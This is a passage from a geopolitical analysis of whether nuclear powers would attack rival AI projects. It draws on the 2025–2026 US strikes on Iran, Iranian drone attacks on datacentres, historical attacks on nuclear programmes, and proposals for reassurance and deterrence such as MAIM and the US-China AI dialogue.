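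American officials stressed different aims at different times. In a report to Congress on 2 March, the White House (2026) accused Iran of still seeking nuclear weapons and called its missiles a direct threat to American forces. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) began with protecting American forces, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and regional allies. In April, a State Department statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) listed Iran's missiles and navy first and nuclear weapons last. By November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was defining victory as an Iran that could never have a nuclear weapon, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

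Fear of an Iranian bomb probably explains less of the 2026 attack than of the 2025 one. CSIS found that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main nuclear sites since the first strikes. But the wider aims may also be connected to the bomb. The ambassador wrote in his letter that Iran was building missiles to overwhelm the region's air defences and so shield its nuclear programme while rebuilding it. On this argument, the US had to attack before Iran became too strong to attack. A might reason the same way about AI if it expected B's cyber and conventional power to protect B's datacentres from attack long before B could threaten A's missiles.

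Iran never put the American nuclear arsenal at risk, so the American deterrent was secure both times the US attacked. The attacks count against any general rule that secure states do not start preventive wars. They don't refute the narrower claim that secure states do not start such wars against nuclear powers, because Iran could not threaten American survival in return. They also give only weak support to the dominance view, because the US was protecting its allies and its position in one region, and nobody expected Iran to dominate the US.

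The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). But by November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the bombed sites, and it refused to resume inspections while the US was threatening it. Nobody outside Iran could account for its highly enriched uranium, which JNS puts at 972 pounds (about 440 kg), enriched to just short of weapons grade. The agency also didn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The strikes therefore set the programme back and left it smaller, but inspectors, who had been able to see part of it before, could now see hardly any of it. An attack on an AI project could have the same effect, and a copy of an AI model is much easier to hide than 440 kg of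 uranium.

### What made attacks more likely between 1941 and 2000

Individual cases can mislead because most of the famous ones ended in an attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In their statistical analysis, the main predictors of either were a history of violent conflict between the two states, widely differing foreign policies, and a highly authoritarian government in the target state.

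The coefficient for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers later obtained the same coefficient from the original data and code.

In a 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps report that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter attackers. States accept substantial harm to themselves if they think the other country's bomb would seriously threaten them. The Iran war fits this finding. More than a decade before it, Fuhrmann warned that Iran might respond to an American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The US attacked despite that risk, and Iran did close the strait.

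In several of Fuhrmann's own examples, however, governments did worry about the consequences of attacking. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. Bush worried about blowback from attacking Syria, and American officials thought that attacks on China and North Korea would not be worth the consequences. Fuhrmann acknowledges that many of these considerations were statistically insignificant in the study. This may be because the data include attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. A case still counts if fear of retaliation stops the government at the last minute, so the deterrent effect may hardly show up.

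The finding about retaliation has a more basic limit when applied to AI. The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was conventional. In the threshold calculation for attacking B, conventional retaliation is part of the direct cost of the attack (c). The finding is therefore not evidence about the risk of nuclear war (e × N), which sceptics expect to deter A.

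Another predictor is past conflict. The US and China fought each other in Korea, which should make an attack by either one more likely. The target's type of government also matters. Fuhrmann notes that every state attacked over a nuclear programme before it had the bomb was a non-democracy. If that pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than the reverse, because only China is authoritarian. It may not carry over, because attackers worried about authoritarian states mainly for seeming more likely to use the bomb, and Beijing might find a democracy with superintelligence just as frightening.

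The commitment problem also seems to affect when states attack. A cross-country statistical analysis by Sobek, Foster and Robison supports the idea that a nuclear weapons programme gives rivals a reason to use force before it is complete. The same should apply to AI if rivals can tell how close a project is to completion.

### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Fuhrmann's survey contains very few cases in which the target had nuclear weapons. They include the American debate of the 1950s, the Soviet threat of 1969, and Libya's hope of bombing Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge for Osirak, which neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would support. The only actual attack came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the Gulf War and missed by a long way. Israel did not retaliate. Iraq was already under heavy American bombing, so Iraq's decision is weak evidence of what a government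 at peace would risk.

The fear behind most of these cases also differs from fear of disarmament. If Iraq had built a bomb in the 1980s, Israel would still have had its own, and each country could have destroyed much of the other. If B's AI disarmed A, B could destroy A without A being able to retaliate in kind. That is arguably worse for A, so past attacks on nuclear programmes may understate A's willingness to attack. But Israel could bomb Osirak without risking nuclear retaliation, and A could not bomb B's datacentres so safely, so the same cases may overstate A's willingness. There is no good way to tell which difference matters more.

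The two cases closest to a real fear of disarmament are the United States in 1954, over its bombers, and the Soviet Union from the 1960s to the 1980s, over its missiles. Both governments protected their forces better instead of going to war. But these are only two cases, and both governments had years to respond.

The record also contains little evidence about covert sabotage. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data end in 2000, about a decade before the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the US and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Stuxnet suggests that a government may hack a nuclear programme years before it is willing to bomb it, but this target, too, had no nuclear weapons. If one nuclear power has secretly sabotaged another's weapons research, the public may never have heard of it.

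### Iran's strikes on Amazon datacentres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel began their second attack on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps across the Gulf lost service. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that this was probably the first deliberate air attack on datacentres in a war.

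Kahn quotes Iran's Fars News Agency as saying that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the centres' role "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". This stated motive had nothing to do with slowing American AI development. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives a similar account. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, and several news organisations reported that it used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. But nobody has shown that the damaged sites were doing this work. An air force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the US keeps classified work in facilities on US soil.

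Later Iranian statements were also about AI already in use. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened 18 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It claimed that American technology and AI firms were "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets" (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*). Two days later, the IRGC said it had hit an Oracle datacentre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026).

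The strikes were therefore wartime attacks on facilities that Iran believed were helping its enemy, and they are not evidence that a state would attack to prevent a rival's future AI. Iran gave its military explanation only for Bahrain, while the two sites its drones hit directly were in the UAE, so it may also have wanted to punish the Gulf states economically. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* adds that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a datacentre in Tehran the same month. If so, both sides were treating datacentres as wartime targets, much as earlier armies treated telephone exchanges.

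One threat came closer to the scenario in the AI literature. On 3 April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the US if completed as planned. But according to Small Wars Journal (2026), he threatened to strike it if Trump carried out a threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. IT Brief Australia quotes him extending the threat to power plants, energy infrastructure and any similar company in the region with American shareholders. Iran was threatening valuable targets to protect its own infrastructure, and the campus served that purpose whether or not it would ever produce superintelligence.

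The strikes are better evidence of whether such an attack would work. Cheap drones took several large facilities offline without destroying the buildings, and Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the cooling equipment is enough. He expects more attacks of this kind as AI becomes more important. Iran also hit American companies' property without provoking a nuclear response, but the sites were in other countries and the US was already bombing Iran. That makes the strikes weak evidence of how the US would respond if a nuclear power fired a missile at a datacentre in Virginia in peacetime.

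## How the motive changes who attacks, when, what they hit and what reassures them

The two fears suggest different answers about which nuclear power might attack an AI project and what might persuade it not to. Past attacks are a poor guide to either question, and the answers are mostly inferences because nobody has yet attacked an AI project out of either fear.

### Which states would attack

If the motive is fear of disarmament, the most likely attacker is a state whose standing depends mostly on its nuclear weapons. Russia is the clearest example. Its economy is far smaller than America's or China's, and other great powers treat it as an equal mainly because of its arsenal. North Korea depends on its weapons even more, but it has little way to damage an American AI project except by hacking. China's arsenal is smaller than Russia's and may be easier to destroy, but China would still be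 a leading economic power without it.

Delaney pointed to Russia for a different reason, its weakness in AI. A state that can't compete in AI has reason to fear both disarmament and dominance, so that weakness doesn't show which fear would drive Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja add that American promises to use AI peacefully would not reassure Moscow. So far, however, Russia has responded to threats to its deterrent by building weapons that can get past American defences. It probably wouldn't attack unless it had lost faith in such measures.

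Fear of dominance points more towards China. Russia has been much poorer than the US for decades, so it has less economic standing left to lose. China wants to match or overtake the US in every field through science and technology, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a moratorium on frontier AI, enforced by airstrikes on rogue datacentres if necessary. MIRI published the essay in a series that gives only the authors' own views.)

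But China doesn't seem to expect to be dominated. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no foreseeable strategic defeat. Chinese experts apparently think that spreading AI through the economy will matter as much as having the best models. Similarly, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up. China may therefore have the most to lose from American dominance but not yet fear it much.

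Fear of dominance could also push the leading state to attack, so the US might target a Chinese project that was about to catch up. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies, although a monopolist might act from ambition rather than fear.

Fear of wider dominance also gives a motive to states with no nuclear weapons to lose, from Iran to America's allies. Few of them could do much harm to an American project, and the allies depend on the US for protection.

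### When they would attack

A state that fears disarmament can sometimes wait. If the danger is a fleet of submarine-hunting drones or a shield of interceptors, B has to build it first, and A may see it. A state that fears dominance has no particular weapon to look for, so it would have to watch B's AI industry. It might act when AI began to automate AI research or when B's lead in computing power grew too large, and both would probably happen well before B had any new weapon. But a state that expected better software to disarm it would also have to act early.

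Neither of these early signs appears at a definite moment. Suppose A decides to attack once B has ten times A's computing power. B now has twice as much, and the ratio grows by 10% a month. B will pass the limit in about 17 months, but little will have changed from the month before, and A's spies could easily misjudge the ratio by more than 10%.

A would find the decision easier if it had a red line, a limit that it announced in advance and threatened to enforce. The MIRI essay tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. B must be unable to reach the dangerous outcome without crossing it, and A must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly.

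The author thinks Hendrycks's proposed line, fully automated AI research, comes too late. A company might let an AI write software on its own, which most governments would accept, and soon afterwards use the same AI to build a cyberweapon that disables a rival's nuclear arsenal. The rival would have to notice the change and react almost at once.

A could instead draw the line at AI that is merely capable of automating research, but then it would have to know what B's models could do. Even developers can't reliably predict this, because a model they train to program well will probably also be better at AI research, and they can extend its abilities after training in ways they didn't foresee. A would have to judge those abilities from a distance.

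Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because A would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but the author thinks states would have reason to resist this as blackmail. The essay instead proposes a much earlier line, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but the line would hold back advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits.

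Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of this kind five months later. Like Delaney, they think a limit need not be exact, and they point out that laws use words as loose as "reasonable" to constrain people. They agree that a limit as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but expect continuing talks to clarify the limits. If inspections became possible, states could use them to enforce earlier limits that left more time to react.

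A would still have to choose when to attack. Mazarr doubts there will be an obvious moment, because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive much sooner in some fields than in others.

The problem is less serious for a state that fears only disarmament. It could set limits on weapons, such as a maximum number of interceptors in orbit, much as arms control treaties have limited missiles. It would need limits on AI itself only if it expected software to do the damage, or expected to see the weapons too late to stop them. A state that fears dominance has little to limit except AI and the economy built on it. A limit on chips would suit such a state, but B would have to give up much of the growth it wanted from AI.

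### What they would hit, and how hard

If A fears nuclear disarmament, its targets are the programmes that threaten its missiles and submarines, and the AI used in those programmes. A state that fears wider dominance would target most of its rival's AI industry, including commercial datacentres, chip plants and the power stations that supply them. However, if A thought that a general superintelligence would disarm it, it would want to hit the same project as a state that feared dominance.

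Private ownership may not protect these sites. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Fear of dominance gives A more targets than fear of disarmament does, but less reason to risk attacking any one of them. Suppose, using the earlier illustrative losses of 100 for disarmament and 30 for dominance, that a single military programme gives B a 20% chance of disarming A. A missile strike that halves this chance would reduce A's expected loss by 10, which is more than the 7 A expects to lose by striking. Now suppose that ten AI companies together give B a 40% chance of dominating A, with each contributing four percentage points. Halving one company's contribution would reduce A's expected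 loss by only 0.6, so A would not bomb it. Striking all ten would reduce the expected loss by 6, but A would surely expect to lose more than 7 by doing so.

Hacking the companies one at a time would not be worthwhile either, because removing a fifth of one company's contribution is worth only 0.24, compared with the earlier expected loss of 1. Fear of dominance would therefore justify many low-risk operations, such as espionage and minor sabotage that nobody could trace, but few that B would regard as acts of war.

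A would do better to target something all ten companies need. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A might do this without attacking B's territory, by refusing to sell materials or, at much greater risk, by blockading Taiwan. The US already does the mildest version of this by restricting chip sales to China.

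According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably do little more than slow B down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. AI chips are more varied and widely spread than centrifuges, and B could stop an attack on them by turning off the power. In tabletop exercises the author knows of, the US and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue at a slower pace.

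Missiles have the same problem. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a bigger obstacle for a state that fears dominance, because it has more to destroy. A state that fears disarmament might need to hit only a few sites, but they would be military ones. If A bombed the centre that B used to track A's submarines, B might think A was preparing a nuclear attack.

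Delaney describes one attack that could reach most of B's AI industry at once. Electromagnetic pulses from a few nuclear weapons detonated high in the atmosphere would damage power grids and electronics across the US, perhaps setting American AI back by years. They would also do enormous harm to the wider economy, which a state that feared dominance might want. But using nuclear weapons would require a far stronger justification than a fear that barely justifies bombing one building.

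### Promises not to "trample" other countries

B could try to prevent an attack by making A less afraid. Patell and Guest consider how the US could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, or threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They call this a strategy of restraint, and see it as a way for the US to protect itself from a very damaging war rather than as a favour to its adversaries.

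Such a promise is hard to believe because AI could make the US so rich that penalties hardly matter, and because American leaders, or their aims, may change. Patell and Guest call these the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem.

Political scientists have long studied costly signals, in which a state backs up its words by accepting some loss. Patell and Guest adapt four kinds. Suppose B would lose 20 in a preventive war. An aggressive government in B would gain 50 from dominating A, and a restrained one would gain nothing.

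- Sunk costs: B spends money now that it never gets back. A restrained B would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive B would pay up to 70, because it would also be protecting its chance to gain 50. There is no price that only a restrained B would pay, so A learns nothing.
- Instalment costs: B pays later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base. These fail for much the same reason.
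- Tying hands: B arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. A penalty of at least 50 would stop even an aggressive B.
- Reducible costs: B pays up front and gets the money back if it behaves. This also works if the amount is at least 50.

Governments usually commit themselves by making a public promise, so that breaking it would damage their reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the US gained from it, and a dominant US might not care what other countries thought. If AI raised the US's gain from trampling from 50 to 500, a penalty of 50 would no longer deter it.

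A large enough penalty would also solve the type-shift problem, because it would deter any government, however aggressive. But a penalty could prove too small if a future government wants dominance more than the penalty's designers expected.

Patell and Guest therefore consider larger and more concrete penalties. The US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If the US trampled a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The US might try to retake them by force, but it would then have to attack both the host and the rival at once. It is also unclear how many chips would be enough.

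Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", their term for steps that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. The US could build AI that lacked the abilities needed for trampling, or AI that refused to help with it even when its operators asked. Either would completely reassure rivals if they believed it, but Patell and Guest give several reasons why rivals might not. Nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and also satisfy themselves that there were no secret ones. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

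Some guarantees could apply to weapons instead. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, but both sides would have an incentive to fool the weapons' attack detection. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its own location.

For the near future, Patell and Guest propose more modest steps. The US could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI should behave, tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before using force. Several of these steps together might be enough, though no single one would be. They admit that some could backfire by making it look as if the US expected to have frightening new weapons soon.

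### Which measures answer which fear

Patell and Guest don't separate the two fears. A US promise not to threaten a rival's survival would offer some reassurance about a disarming strike, an invasion or the overthrow of its government, but the US would not be promising to let the rival keep up. They suggest that a restrained US might simply use AI to "outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries". A state that feared only for its survival could accept that, but it is much of what a state worried about dominance would fear.

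Some possible measures compare as follows.

| What B could offer | Fear of disarmament | Fear of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to leave A's nuclear forces alone, with limits on interceptors and submarine tracking | Helps a lot if A can check | Hardly helps |
| AI that refuses to violate other countries' sovereignty | Helps if A can check | Helps against subversion, but not against being outgrown |
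| Chips held abroad as security | Helps if the penalty is large enough | Helps only if the terms cover coercion short of trampling |
| Access to B's best AI | Helps A to protect its forces | Helps a lot until B withdraws it |
| Guaranteed trade or a share of the gains | Hardly helps | Helps with economic fears |
| Agreed limits on both sides' computing power | Helps | Helps, but both sides give up growth |

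Sharing AI might make B fear disarmament itself, because A could use a copy of B's best model to search for B's submarines. B could keep the model on its own computers and sell access, but A would then depend on a service that B could cut off. Chips in a third country might be a compromise if both states could use them and neither could easily seize them. The MIRI essay mentions combining threats with credible promises to share benefits, but leaves this for future research.

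B may need to relieve only one of A's two fears, because they add up in A's calculation and easing either could be enough to make a missile strike no longer worthwhile. But B won't know which fear matters more to A, and A has an incentive to name whichever one would win it the larger concession.

### Making an attack pointless

Two RAND proposals rely less on B's promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the US to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep American leaders' options open, without trying to win the race to AGI or restricting progress.

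Countermeasures to new weapons would give the US less reason to fear disarmament, and resilient datacentres would give a rival less to gain from attacking. Neither would do much to calm a rival that feared being outgrown, and resilience might alarm it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state hardens its AI projects while refusing inspections, its rivals can take this as confirmation of hostile intent. A rival might even attack earlier, before the hardening was complete. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work would do almost the opposite, building datacentres in remote places and leaving them open to cyberattack, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war.

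Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its whole society harder to damage. Both would keep the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

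The plan addresses both fears, since keeping up in AI protects a state from dominance and a secure ability to retaliate protects it from a disarming strike. It depends on AI advancing gradually, and Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold could change the calculation. It also suits China much better than Russia, because China is months behind and can invest to keep up, while Russia has no serious AI industry and would have to rely on its arsenal and on promises it has little reason to believe.

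### The US-China dialogue

In late September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to start talks on AI. China's foreign ministry said the talks would cover AI's risks and benefits, and that the two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

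By 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established, while the two governments were still setting up the incident channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear from his quoted remarks whether the formal round planned for November had taken place.

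The topics concern accidents and misuse more than either fear. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. This fits Mazarr's view that the main danger is a growing number of separate threats, few of them from other great powers. Nothing in these reports suggests that the two governments planned to discuss submarine tracking, missile defence or the sharing of AI's economic gains.

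The incident channel could still keep A from mistaking an accident for the attack it feared. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, both countries' leaders should hear about it quickly. This use is the most relevant to a state that fears disarmament, because if it suddenly lost contact with its missiles, it might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible.

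The talks do not include Russia, and McGuire thinks the summit's modest results may already be close to the most that the two countries can agree on for now. Patell and Guest think diplomatic assurances are too easy to give to be credible when the stakes are this high, but they think regular meetings give governments a place to negotiate commitments that require more sacrifice and to find out whether a rival feels reassured.
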